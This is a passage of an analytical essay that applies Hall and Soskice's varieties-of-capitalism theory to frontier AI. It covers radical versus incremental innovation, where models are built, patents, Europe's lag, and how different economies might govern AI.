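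Deep capital markets are a weaker alternative explanation, because Hall and Soskice's theory already counts market finance among the liberal institutions. British finance has not had the same effect, however. Soskice attributes this to the Bank of England's long tacit control over British finance, whereas American finance was scattered among many lightly regulated institutions. Local politicians had resisted national banks, and a 1927 law prohibited banks from opening branches across state lines.

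Immigration could help explain the American lead because scientists carry know-how that nobody has written down. Taylor lists the migration of scientists and engineers among the ways such knowledge travels, along with foreign study, joint research and foreign investment. He compares the number of science and engineering graduate students each country had in the United States in 1964–74 with its citation-weighted patents in 1975–95, and concludes that international ties may well matter. But large countries will tend to have more of both. The comparison also concerns what other countries gained from American universities, not what the United States gained from immigrants.

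Soskice roughly measures scientific leadership by where Nobel laureates worked, and the United States leads by a wide margin after 1945. He counts laureates regardless of nationality, so a physicist who fled Germany for an American university adds to the American total. The measure therefore fits the immigration account as well as Soskice's. If immigration explains much of the American lead, a change in visa policy could erode it within a few years and also make it harder for the government to hire its own experts.

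### External threats

Taylor (2016), in *The Politics of Innovation*, proposes a theory of "creative insecurity" to explain how innovative a country is, and denies that domestic institutions and policies determine this. New technology creates losers, such as workers in the old industry and the owners of its factories, who use politics to slow it down. A government is more likely to overrule them when the country faces a serious outside threat, which can be military or economic, such as having to export to pay for imported food and fuel.

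In his 2018 talk, Taylor reported that countries with higher levels of external threat had higher innovation rates between 1975 and 1995. He also scored more than 30 countries on whether external threats outweighed domestic tensions. The evidence for the scores includes past wars, dependence on imported food and energy, few strikes, and low inequality. Coordinated wage bargaining tends to produce the last two, so a high score may partly reflect the institutions that Taylor wants to rule out as an explanation. The theory also concerns how much a country innovates, and does little to explain whether the innovation is radical. Researchers at Georgia Tech have since added a second motive, "creative ambition", to explain China's push into fields without entrenched incumbents, which makes the theory more flexible but harder to refute.

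The history of American research spending fits Taylor's argument fairly well. Soskice reports that the federal share of research funding fell from over half in the mid-1980s to a third a decade later, as the Soviet threat faded, and to less than a quarter by 2015. During the Cold War, a president could present research as protecting the whole nation. Afterwards, members of Congress could see that most of the benefits went to a few rich cities, which many of them did not represent.

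Under Taylor's theory, American technology policy should depend more on rivalry with other powers than on the country's type of economy. A government that feels threatened will probably support its developers. It may also be less willing to restrain them, although the theory does not cover that.

### Soskice's separate treatment of the United States

Soskice (2020) attributes American radical innovation to a supportive government and four market-type institutions: competitive and decentralised universities, flexible finance, companies that can grow very fast, and a labour market in which professionals can leave to start a firm and recover if it fails. He calls this combination unique among advanced countries in the twentieth century. He argues that central government in Britain had too much influence over universities and finance, and that careers there were more narrowly defined.

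The paper keeps the United States in the liberal group. Its conclusion describes Britain as, "like the US", a liberal market economy, but one whose market institutions work quite differently. According to *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020*, he took the United States out of the group in a 2022 article, arguing that the country plays a unique role in disruptive innovation.

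Most of Soskice's evidence is historical, and much of it is persuasive about how American institutions developed. But an explanation built from the features of one country is very hard to test on that country. He suggests that China's formally different institutions serve the same function, which would provide a second case, but he does not develop the comparison in detail.

Defenders of the original theory can reply that its two types are ideal types, which are deliberate simplifications, so an unusual country does not refute them. Crouch's criticism anticipates this reply. A researcher should work out the logic of an ideal type before comparing countries with it, but he thinks Hall and Soskice built features of the American economy into their definition of a liberal one. An ideal type can survive exceptions, but an exception weakens it when that country supplied most of the evidence for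 the type.

In his revised account, Soskice thinks that the four market institutions are still in place but that federal support has shrunk considerably. American policy can therefore change a great deal while the type of economy stays the same. To predict that policy, one would need to know whether a president can persuade Congress that the benefits will reach most states.

### When opposed rules check each other

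Witt and Jackson, who compared 22 OECD countries, argued that the successful mixtures of liberal and coordinated institutions worked because one institution can check another's excesses. Investors who watch quarterly profits make a company quick to drop a failing product, but also research that needs ten years to become profitable. Patient investors protect the research but may also protect the failing product. A country with both kinds of investor could avoid both mistakes.

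The United States may be such a mixture. From the 1970s, pressure from financial markets led many large American companies to shrink or close their laboratories, and Block and Keller's prize data suggest that federal laboratories and publicly supported start-ups took over some of the work. Long-term public funding would then have made up for private investors' focus on short-term returns. But Soskice thinks the government also retreated from basic science, so nobody fully replaced the corporate laboratories.

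The argument's weakness is that almost any successful country contains some mixture of types, so it is easy to find a helpful one afterwards. A useful version would predict which mixtures fail. Crouch recommends asking how much of each type a country contains instead of which type it is, but concedes that nobody can measure this precisely. Under this approach, someone predicting a particular policy would look at the institution it relies on. For example, whether industry associations can write a technical standard may matter more than how the whole economy is classified.

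### What a country already makes

Countries usually move into products that resemble the ones they already export. In *Institutions and Diversification*, Boschma and Capone (2015) used trade data on 1,241 kinds of product from 1995 to 2010 to examine whether institutions strengthen this tendency.

Two products count as related if the same countries tend to be good at making both. Suppose five countries have a comparative advantage in pumps, four have one in turbines, and three have both. A country with an advantage in turbines then has a 3 in 4 chance of having one in pumps, and a country with an advantage in pumps has a 3 in 5 chance of having one in turbines. The proximity of the two products is the smaller figure, 0.6.

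The next step is to measure how close a product is to everything a country already does well:

density = (sum of proximities to the products in which the country has an advantage) ÷ (sum of proximities to all products)

If a new product has proximities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three others, and the country has an advantage only in the first, the density is 0.6. Boschma and Capone then tested how well density predicted whether a country would have an advantage in the product five years later.

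Density mattered everywhere, as expected. The differences in its effect between Hall and Soskice's country groups were in the predicted direction but far from statistically significant. More precise scores for labour relations and corporate governance gave clearer results. The effect of density on entry into new products was 26 per cent stronger in countries with more coordinated labour relations and 16 per cent stronger in those with more coordinated corporate governance. Vocational training gave the opposite of the predicted result in one version of the test and no clear result in another.

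This is among the better evidence that institutions influence what firms can move into, and it suggests that the two-way labels are too coarse to show that influence. But the scores cover only about 20 countries, and data on trade in goods leave out most software. If the finding extends to newer technologies, a forecast for a country would need to account for its present industries as well as its institutions. Those industries might also indicate what its government knows best, since officials are likely to know most about the industries they have dealt with for decades.

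### Countries that change type

Critics have long complained that the theory is static. Crouch notes that German chemicals, machinery, steel and motor vehicles were once at the technological forefront, which is hard to explain if long-standing German institutions favour only small improvements. The institutions have also changed since 1990. Germany stopped taxing companies on gains from selling their shareholdings in 2002, which made it cheaper to unwind the old network of cross-ownership, and the Hartz labour reforms of 2003–05 loosened the rules on temporary agency work. Several Nordic countries liberalised too, which is why Schneider and Paunescu regrouped them.

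Moving countries between groups leaves two problems. Boschma and Capone found that export specialisation roughly matched the two types in the 1970s and 1980s, but less so afterwards. France and Ireland moved away from the pattern despite little institutional reform. The groups also depend on what the researcher measures. *Changes in varieties of capitalism* uses 24 indicators to divide 34 OECD countries into five varieties. It also describes an earlier study, Farkas (2016), that put Germany, Britain and France in the same cluster.

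Hall (2022) has since offered a more historical account, describing three successive "growth regimes" in the rich democracies since the war: modernisation, liberalisation and knowledge-based growth. In each, firms' practices and government policies reinforced one another. This account partly answers the critics, but it also means that a country's type in 2001 is not enough to predict its policy 25 years later. Any forecast should start from recent measurements and allow for pressures that affect all rich countries at once.

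### A third, state-led type

Some researchers would add a type of capitalism in which the government leads. Crouch discusses Vivien Schmidt's version, which distinguishes market capitalism, managed capitalism (in which the state encourages firms to cooperate) and state capitalism (in which it intervenes directly). Her main example of state capitalism is France. Political scientists already used such three-way divisions in the 1980s, before Hall and Soskice's theory. These went out of fashion in the 1990s, when economic reforms made government control of credit look outdated.

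A state-led type would remedy an omission, but it risks grouping together governments that do very different things. Crouch observes that Schmidt's description of the French state would also suit the American one in defence. The means of intervention matter too, since owning a company is a different policy from giving a research grant to a start-up. Bortolotti, Fotak and Wolfe (2017) found that state-owned companies produce fewer patents per dollar invested than private ones, although other patents cite theirs just as often.

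Defenders of Hall and Soskice can reasonably reply that public research money may produce radical innovation only where markets are fluid. An American grant to a new firm works best if a scientist can leave a laboratory to run it, an investor will fund the next stage, and another employer will hire the scientist if the firm fails. France has had an active state without such fluid markets, Britain has had liberal markets without as much public support, and Taylor puts both among the middling innovators. This suggests that the American lead depends on both public money and fluid markets, but three countries are too few to be sure, particularly when the successful one is also by far the largest.

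If state leadership is a separate type, it complicates the prediction that governments do best with policies suited to how their firms coordinate. Officials who fund companies, buy from them or used to run them can get information directly, and can change policy without first persuading an industry association. They may also be reluctant to impose costs on firms whose success they helped fund.

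## Whether frontier AI is radical or incremental innovation

Hall and Soskice classified software as a radically innovative industry, so they would probably have classified frontier AI the same way. But the patent studies showed that a single label for a whole industry is not very informative, and frontier AI includes many entirely new goods as well as many small improvements to existing ones.

### New products and new firms

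ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a new kind of product for most of its users. So are the agents that can now write and test software for hours with little supervision.

Some gains in ability have also been abrupt. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. But the rise since 2024 has been close to a straight line. That would fit one large change in method followed by many smaller ones, although the index measures only results, not their causes.

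American frontier AI firms resemble those in Hall and Soskice's account of radical innovation. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. California makes such departures easier because its courts do not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining or starting a competitor.

Investors have put far more money into these firms than into firms elsewhere. The Next Web (2026) reported private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude government funds, which matter more in China, so the gap in total investment is smaller. California alone received $218 billion, more than three-quarters of the American total. A theory about national institutions does not easily explain this concentration, since companies in Ohio operate under the same federal securities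 and antitrust law.

### One design, made much larger

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes long-run progress in AI to compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), data, and algorithmic efficiency (the performance developers get from a given amount of compute). It cites work by Kaplan and colleagues, who found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its compute, data and size grow. The relationship held over a millionfold range. If progress came from abrupt breakthroughs, we would expect a less regular curve.

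Most leading language models still use versions of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this design and later improvements each contributed to gains in training efficiency. Ho and colleagues had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000.

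Gundlach and his co-authors trained small models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together predicts a 21.7-fold total reduction, while the measured total was 7.9-fold.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, by contrast grew with the amount of compute. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. By extrapolation, it was about 77 times as efficient at the compute scale of 2017 and 352 times at that of 2023.

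The other large gain came from correcting an influential 2020 recipe that had led developers to spend too much of a growing budget on bigger models and too little on more data. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a better recipe in 2022.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
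| All the smaller changes together | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. For the transformer, the calculation is log(352) ÷ log(3,360) = 0.72.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been "punctuated", with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. This supports calling the transformer a radical innovation. The better balance between model size and training data is harder to classify, because it adjusted an existing process but improved it by much more than an incremental change usually does.

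The results also expose a gap in Hall and Soskice's definition, which rests on the size of a change. The transformer was a fairly modest improvement when run on a small computer but an enormous one in a large data centre, and much of its effect came from years of steady investment after it was invented. The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. For a series of ever larger transformers with one common modification, Gundlach and his co-authors calculate that efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM but does not grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

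*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale partly because they were already scaling up, and that a long shortage of compute might lead them to algorithms that make better use of small training runs. The paper also gives an extreme example of how tightly algorithms and compute could be linked, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stops growing at some level T, ability cannot rise beyond T squared, so doubling the compute quadruples the ceiling.

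The estimates for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had only 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They are also lower than Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many untested improvements might explain the gap. The study ends before reasoning models, which by another estimate are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

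Data are the least well measured of the three inputs. Gundlach and his co-authors left improvements in data out of their total because the existing estimates were too uncertain. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, after its developers removed duplicates and selected their training data carefully. This kind of sorting and checking is probably the closest that work on frontier models comes to the incremental improvement that Hall and Soskice described in factories.

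### The cost of staying at the frontier

Compute appears to have contributed more than algorithms. Gundlach and his co-authors cite a rise in training compute of seven orders of magnitude over about a decade, while the algorithmic gains they could reconstruct amount to roughly three and a half. On a logarithmic scale, compute would account for about two-thirds of the combined increase. This split is rough because the transformer's gain depended on having the compute.

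Such spending favours large companies. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and only one to a university working alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. New firms also depend on older ones. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral relied on large technology companies for cash and computing resources, and that the founders of several other start-ups had given up ambitious plans and joined Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

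Large fixed investment does not by itself make innovation incremental. In 2001, Hall and Soskice linked incremental innovation to secure, skilled workers and patient investors. A data centre needs patient investors but few such workers. Their theory associates patient investment with German finance, yet American companies made the largest long-term investments in AI, partly because the biggest had profits from search, advertising and cloud computing to spend. The theory barely covers this source of money, which does not fit well under either venture capital or patient bank lending.

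### Where frontier models are built

Stanford HAI counts notable models using a list from Epoch AI, which selects them by hand for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. The table adds the group in which Hall and Soskice placed each country.

| Place | Notable models, 2025 | Group |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | Liberal |
| China | 30 | Not classified |
| South Korea | 5 | Not classified |
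| Canada | 1 | Liberal |
| Britain | 1 | Liberal |
| France | 1 | Ambiguous |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Not classified |

Europe produced 2 notable models in total, so Germany had none. This fits the prediction for coordinated economies. Support for the prediction about liberal economies again depends on the United States. At the American rate per head, Britain would have produced about 10 notable models and Canada about 6. South Korea came much closer to that rate than either did, and four of its five models came from LG, a family-controlled conglomerate very different from a Californian start-up.

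A notable model need not be at the frontier. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

The lag is also short for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the first months of 2026, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. Gaining 8 points would take about seven months at the longer-run pace of 14 points a year, so the lag's length depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Stanford HAI found, on a different measure, that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

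A follower can catch up quickly even when the original advance was large, because it knows that the method works, can read much of the published research, and avoids the failed experiments. But China's record is evidence against the view that only liberal institutions can support work this close to the frontier. If Chinese firms can stay within a few months of the leaders for three years, they must be making many improvements of their own.

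Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. This decline may soon show whether immigration explains much of the American lead.

### A British, a French and a German laboratory

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Britain supported the founding of a laboratory that did radical work, as Hall and Soskice would expect of a liberal economy, but an American company paid for its growth. Because of the purchase, the statistics also understate Britain's strength. Epoch AI describes the whole frontier as American, yet its data list Google DeepMind under both the United States and Britain. The laboratory's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher in late 2025 than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Google had 12 notable models that year and Britain had 1, so at least 11 of Google's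 did not count as British.

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, resembles the American spin-offs in that its three founders had worked for DeepMind and Meta. French labour law restricts dismissals, but it does not stop researchers from resigning to start a company. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of €21 billion (Riehl 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*), but it has stayed behind the frontier. Its Medium 3 model scored about 135 on the Capabilities Index in May 2025, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed in September 2024. Hall and Soskice made no firm prediction for France, so Mistral is not evidence for or against their theory.

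The German case fits their theory best. Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, set out to build large language models to compete with American ones. In 2024 it turned to a business that did not require the enormous spending needed to maintain a leading model. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Fortune that merely having a European language model was "not sufficient as a business model". He blamed the industry's consolidation and the expensive contest for computing power that followed.

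People close to Aleph Alpha also complained of slow decisions. Hall and Soskice expected German companies to decide slowly because so many people have a say, but ordinary management problems can also slow a start-up. Computing costs would also have been a problem for a company of Aleph Alpha's size in any country.

heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha* describes how Andrulis later gave up the top job and managers close to the Schwarz Group, a German retail conglomerate and shareholder, took over. In September 2026 Aleph Alpha agreed terms to combine with Cohere, a larger Canadian developer. Riehl reports that the two companies call the deal a merger, but that a source familiar with it described it as a purchase by Cohere. The Schwarz Group promised €500 million for the combined company, which will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin if regulators approve. German money was therefore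 available for a company selling AI that lets businesses and governments keep their data at home. These customers need extensive adaptation and lasting support, and providing that suits German strengths better than racing to train the largest model.

### Why patents are a poor guide

The tests of Hall and Soskice's theory rely mostly on patents, but several leading AI developers file few or none. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), citing the data firm IFI Claims, reports that OpenAI filed 27 American patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed 7. DeepSeek and xAI filed none for AI, while Samsung filed 682.

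The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) found something similar for generative AI. According to its *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, the largest owner of generative AI patents is SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, with 2,985 inventions published between 2014 and 2025. SoftBank filed almost all of them in 2023. OpenAI had 35 filings worldwide, mostly for product features such as code generation and text editing rather than the basic design of its models. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies chiefly on secrecy and speed. A patent would require the company to publish the invention, and applications usually take about 18 months to appear, by which time a frontier model may be out of date.

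Which country leads also depends on the measure. China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. But American patents received 52 per cent of all forward citations to AI patents granted since 2010. Inventors tend to cite patents from their own country, so neither figure is a clean measure of radical innovation.

Patents are better evidence of how countries apply AI. Danish AI patents cluster in energy and wind power, while computing patents dominate in the United States and China. WIPO lists Bosch, a German engineering company, among the 25 largest owners of generative AI patents. Both cases fit the idea that coordinated economies use new technology to improve industries where they are already strong.

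Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, looked for this kind of application across whole economies. They collected patents on about 258,000 AI inventions, 51,000 traditional robots and 7,600 robots with AI built in. Using the years 1980 to 2018, they tested whether the three kinds of patent were cointegrated in each economy. Two series are cointegrated if both wander over time but never drift far apart.

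Among Chinese applicants, patents for AI and for AI-equipped robots moved together, as did patents for both kinds of robot, but none of the pairs moved together among American applicants. Guidetti and colleagues connect this difference with how the two systems work: the Chinese state encourages technology companies and manufacturers to collaborate, while the American system leaves such collaboration to the market.

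The study places Europe between the United States and China and likens Japan to China. Its tests by applicant give that reading little support, because European and Japanese applicants, like American ones, showed no cointegration in any pair. Grouping patents by the office that received them did reveal some links. Hall and Soskice would have expected Japan, at least, to build AI into its robots more closely than the United States did. With only 39 yearly observations, though, the tests could easily miss a real link. The data also end four years before ChatGPT, and the study does not identify causes or measure how radical any invention was.

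### The dispute over Europe's lag

Some of the ideas behind AI came from Europe. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, published the LSTM in 1997 while working in Munich and Lugano, and American companies later made heavy use of it. This fits Meelen and colleagues' suggestion that a breakthrough can happen almost anywhere, but institutions influence where the industry grows.

In *EU Innovation Policy: How to Escape the Middle Technology Trap* (2024), Clemens Fuest and four other economists attribute the trap to what European companies specialise in. Relative to the size of the economy, European businesses spend about half as much on research as American ones. That spending is concentrated in medium-technology industries, above all car making, and mostly the same companies have led it for two decades. A car maker that expects good returns from a better engine has little reason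 to enter a field it knows nothing about. The economists want more public money for breakthrough projects, and they want scientists instead of officials to choose them.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reached a similar diagnosis in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) but gave more weight to finance and rules. Nearly 30 per cent of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi blames fragmented markets and a shortage of risk capital. He also counts around 100 technology-focused EU laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

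In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes that digital regulation is the main cause of Europe's lag. She mainly blames the lack of a true single market for digital services, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent. The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants when the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, and the EU's AI Act became law only in 2024. American developers must also follow European rules when they sell in Europe.

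The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because "regulation" covers very different laws. Bradford defends rules on data, competition and AI. The bankruptcy law she blames and the dismissal rules Coatanlem and Coste blame are also regulation. Someone could consistently hold that labour law has held Europe back but digital law has not.

Britain and Canada have no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and each had one notable model in 2025, the same number as France. Removing the Act would therefore probably not be enough to create a frontier industry. The comparison is rough, partly because Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law after leaving. Digital rules may still do harm, since the fixed cost of compliance weighs more on a start-up than on Google, and investors may avoid a sector because they expect future laws. But Bradford seems right that digital regulation is not the main cause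 of the gap, which opened before most of the rules existed and appears in countries that lack some of them.

### Radical parts, incremental parts and safety work

New architectures, the move to reasoning models, and the first chatbots and agents are radical innovations. Tuning a model's components, cleaning its data and adapting it to a hospital or factory are incremental. The huge growth in compute fits neither category well, because it repeats a known method at a cost few companies can afford. Frontier AI is therefore radical in the inventions that opened the field and in many of its products, but the daily work is mostly incremental.

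Most current safety work looks incremental. Developers test a model, find ways it misbehaves, adjust its training or add a filter, and test it again. The work builds on earlier failures and on detailed knowledge of one company's systems. This knowledge is much like the specific assets that Hall and Soskice thought employees with secure jobs would accumulate. Researchers who change employers every year or two may take it with them before anyone writes it down.

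Some safety problems may need a radical advance. Nobody has a reliable way to determine what goals a very capable model has, or to supervise it on tasks that people cannot check. Better versions of today's tests might not solve either problem. A test for a chatbot may also miss the dangers of an agent that acts for days, so an abrupt change in models can make years of safety work less useful.

Both kinds of work are hard for outsiders to do. In 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, which Stanford HAI warns makes it harder for outside researchers to check safety claims. Scale may be another obstacle, because Gundlach and his co-authors found that some algorithms show their full value only in very large training runs. If the same is true of safety methods, a university or government laboratory with little compute could test a method on small models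 and still not know whether it works on frontier models.

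## What the theory predicts about a country's capacity to govern AI

The company that built a frontier model holds most of the information a government needs about it. Officials can demand test results, but they may not know which tests matter, and the company can choose tests its model will pass. Hall and Soskice saw a similar shortage of information as a main reason an economic policy can work in one country and fail in another. They were discussing policies such as worker training and technology programmes, so deriving a prediction about AI takes several further steps.

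### Why firms withhold information

Hall and Soskice thought that governments find it harder to get firms to cooperate with each other than to give them incentives. A ministry that wants more apprentices, for example, does not know which skills each factory will need, and no firm wants to train workers for rivals that train nobody. An older school of political economy had assumed that a government should decide what firms ought to do and then give them incentives to do it.

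Policies that address such needs are coordination-oriented. They require detailed private information from firms, and governments usually run them with business associations. Market-incentive policies need much less cooperation because they work through prices, competition, disclosure or liability. Hall and Soskice's examples of market-incentive policies were tax breaks for poor regions, courses in skills that many employers want, and subsidies for basic research. They did not list disclosure duties or liability law, but these work in a similar way.

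Firms hesitate to share private information with a government because it is powerful and responds to pressures they cannot predict. It might break an agreement and use the information against them. Suppose joining a government programme is worth €10 million to a firm, but the information it must hand over could cost it €100 million if officials later used it against the firm. The firm should join only if it thinks the chance of that is below 10 per cent.

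A business association can make sharing less risky. It is independent of the government and answers to its members, so they trust it with more. It can also monitor them and mildly punish those who break a deal, which would be expensive for officials to do firm by firm. In return for running the policy, the association gains money and authority. Orfeo Fioretos, a contributor to Hall and Soskice's book, cites figures from around 1990 showing that the main federation of German industry covered 95 per cent of firms, while in most British sectors fewer than half belonged to any association.

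Hall and Soskice expected policies that promote coordination to work best in coordinated economies and policies that rely on market incentives to work best in liberal ones. They thought a British government would raise skills more by expanding formal education than by copying German apprenticeships, and that adopting British competition policy in Germany might damage the cooperation German firms rely on.

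They also expected a coordinated economy to deregulate more easily than a liberal one could build cooperation among firms with little experience of it. If this is right, Germany could more easily adopt an American-style disclosure law than the United States could create a German-style association. Pepper Culpepper was more hopeful in his chapter of the same book. He studied attempts to establish apprenticeships in eastern Germany and France, and argued that governments can sometimes build cooperation from nothing by concentrating on "waverers", the firms most likely to join in. The government of a liberal economy might manage this for AI, even if it could not for the whole economy, because it would have only a handful of frontier developers to persuade.

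### When a strong government is at a disadvantage

A business association will share its members' information with a government only if it expects the government to keep its word. Hall and Soskice thought this expectation was reasonable where business could punish a government that broke a bargain, for instance through influence inside a governing party. A government too powerful to be punished may therefore get less information from these associations than a weaker one would.

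The political scientist Stewart Wood develops this argument in Hall and Soskice's book by comparing labour policy in Britain and West Germany. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law, and its successor can repeal it. Between 1961 and 1979, governments of both parties tried to get British firms to coordinate on training, investment, research and wages. These attempts failed because firms had few associations that could organise this, and because they were unwilling to make long-term commitments under policies that might not survive the next election.

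West German governments had to contend with coalition partners, a powerful second chamber and a constitutional court. In the 1980s Helmut Kohl's government considered a change that would have weakened the main trade union confederation on works councils. Candidates had needed signatures from 10 per cent of the workforce, which kept out smaller unions, until the constitutional court rejected the rule. Part of the coalition wanted a new threshold of 3 per cent. Employers objected because they preferred to bargain with a single body that could keep its side of a deal. The final law set the threshold at 5 per cent, and in the next elections the confederation won its largest vote since 1972.

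Wood's evidence comes from one policy area in two countries, so it cannot fully separate the effects of a country's constitution from those of its economy. The distinction matters for the United States, which has a liberal economy but a constitution that, Wood notes, disperses power and discourages radical legislation. American firms should therefore have less reason than British ones to fear a sudden change in the law, but they still lack the associations that would make it easy to share information with the government.

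The argument implies a difficulty in regulating dangerous technologies, because firms are more open with a government they can punish, but such a government may find it hard to penalize them.

### Rules agreed between countries

Hall and Soskice expected governments to support international rules only when the rules did not threaten the institutions that gave their firms an advantage. They acknowledged that governments can misjudge a rule's effect and often have other motives.

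Fioretos tested the idea on the negotiations that led to the Maastricht Treaty of 1991, which created the European Union. He traced many of Britain's conflicts with other members, including its refusal to join the treaty's common social policy, to its wish to protect a liberal labour market. Unlike a label such as "reluctant European", his approach can explain why the same country welcomes European rules in one area and resists them in another. Hall and Soskice similarly explain that EU members often agree to recognise each other's rules because writing a single set would undercut arrangements that some country's firms depend on.

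By extension, governments should agree most easily on AI measures that leave their ways of organising business unchanged, such as exchanging warnings about new dangers. They should find it harder to agree that every country must write its safety standards through the same kind of body. But Hall and Soskice were explaining economic negotiations, and military rivalry could easily matter more for frontier AI.

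### What changes when the technology is dangerous

Hall and Soskice called coordination more effective if it left some participants better off and none worse off. Training can meet that test, since employers gain skilled staff and workers gain better jobs. A safety rule may have to make a developer worse off, for example by delaying a profitable model to protect people who have no part in the negotiation. An association that answers to developers has little reason to volunteer information that would lead to such a delay.

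The developer also has more to lose. If sharing a report about its model could lead officials to block a product worth €2 billion, a benefit of €10 million would justify sharing it only if the chance of a block were below 0.5 per cent. Trust that is enough for a training programme may be far too weak for sharing such a report. But a serious accident at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them, which gives developers a reason to watch each other.

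Associations are also less useful when there are few firms to organise. A government can speak to five developers directly, although the developers may still not trust it. German associations mostly represent companies that use AI, since Germany produced no notable models in 2025. They may learn early that a system is failing in car factories, but they are unlikely to hear about an unreleased American model. The theory's claims about coordinated economies are therefore more plausible for the use of AI in industry than for the development of frontier models.

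*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) distinguishes observability from controllability. Observability is the ability to detect changes, for instance in what AI systems can do, and controllability is having instruments that can alter the course of those changes. Hall and Soskice's argument about information applies mainly to observability. Controllability depends more on legal powers and on whether the developer needs access to the country's market, so a country could be well informed about a danger but unable to stop it.

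### Five predictions

With these reservations, the theory suggests five predictions about how countries will govern frontier AI. Each goes beyond the 2001 book to some degree.

1. Coordinated economies agree on technical standards more easily. This is Hall and Soskice's own view of industrial standards, which German associations negotiate and American companies often settle by competing in the market. Applying it to AI safety is an extension. Competition may work even less well for safety, because a company can win most of the customers without having the best safety tests. But easy agreement has a cost if the members of an association settle on a standard that none of them finds demanding.

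2. Governments shield the industries that their institutions favour. This is an extension of what Hall and Soskice said about international rules, and they were writing about protecting institutions, not particular industries. Germany should resist AI rules that burden its machinery and car makers, and the United States should resist rules that burden frontier developers.

3. In coordinated economies, governments learn about AI through associations. In liberal ones, they learn through disclosure duties, lawsuits and whistleblowers. The claim about associations is Hall and Soskice's, though not for AI, and the rest is an extension. The theory is unclear about whistleblowers. An American engineer who speaks out can find another job more easily, but a German one is harder to dismiss.

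4. Liberal economies change their rules faster, and coordinated economies keep theirs steadier. Hall and Soskice wrote that negotiated economies often adjust more slowly, though with results that can be just as good. Wood expected policy to be steadier in Germany than in Britain, but mainly because of the two countries' political systems. His argument gives no reason to expect quick legislation from the US Congress, although a president can change much of federal policy without it. The extension to AI is also complicated by American federalism, since CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes an unresolved tension between federal policy and state laws.

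5. Countries of the same type govern AI in similar ways. This is an extension, and it is plausible only if most of the other predictions hold. *Digital Empires*, a book by Anu Bradford, offers a rival grouping. As *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, Bradford contrasts a market-driven American model of digital regulation with a Chinese one led by the party-state and a separate European one. That grouping would put Germany with France, because they share EU law, and it does not say where Japan belongs.

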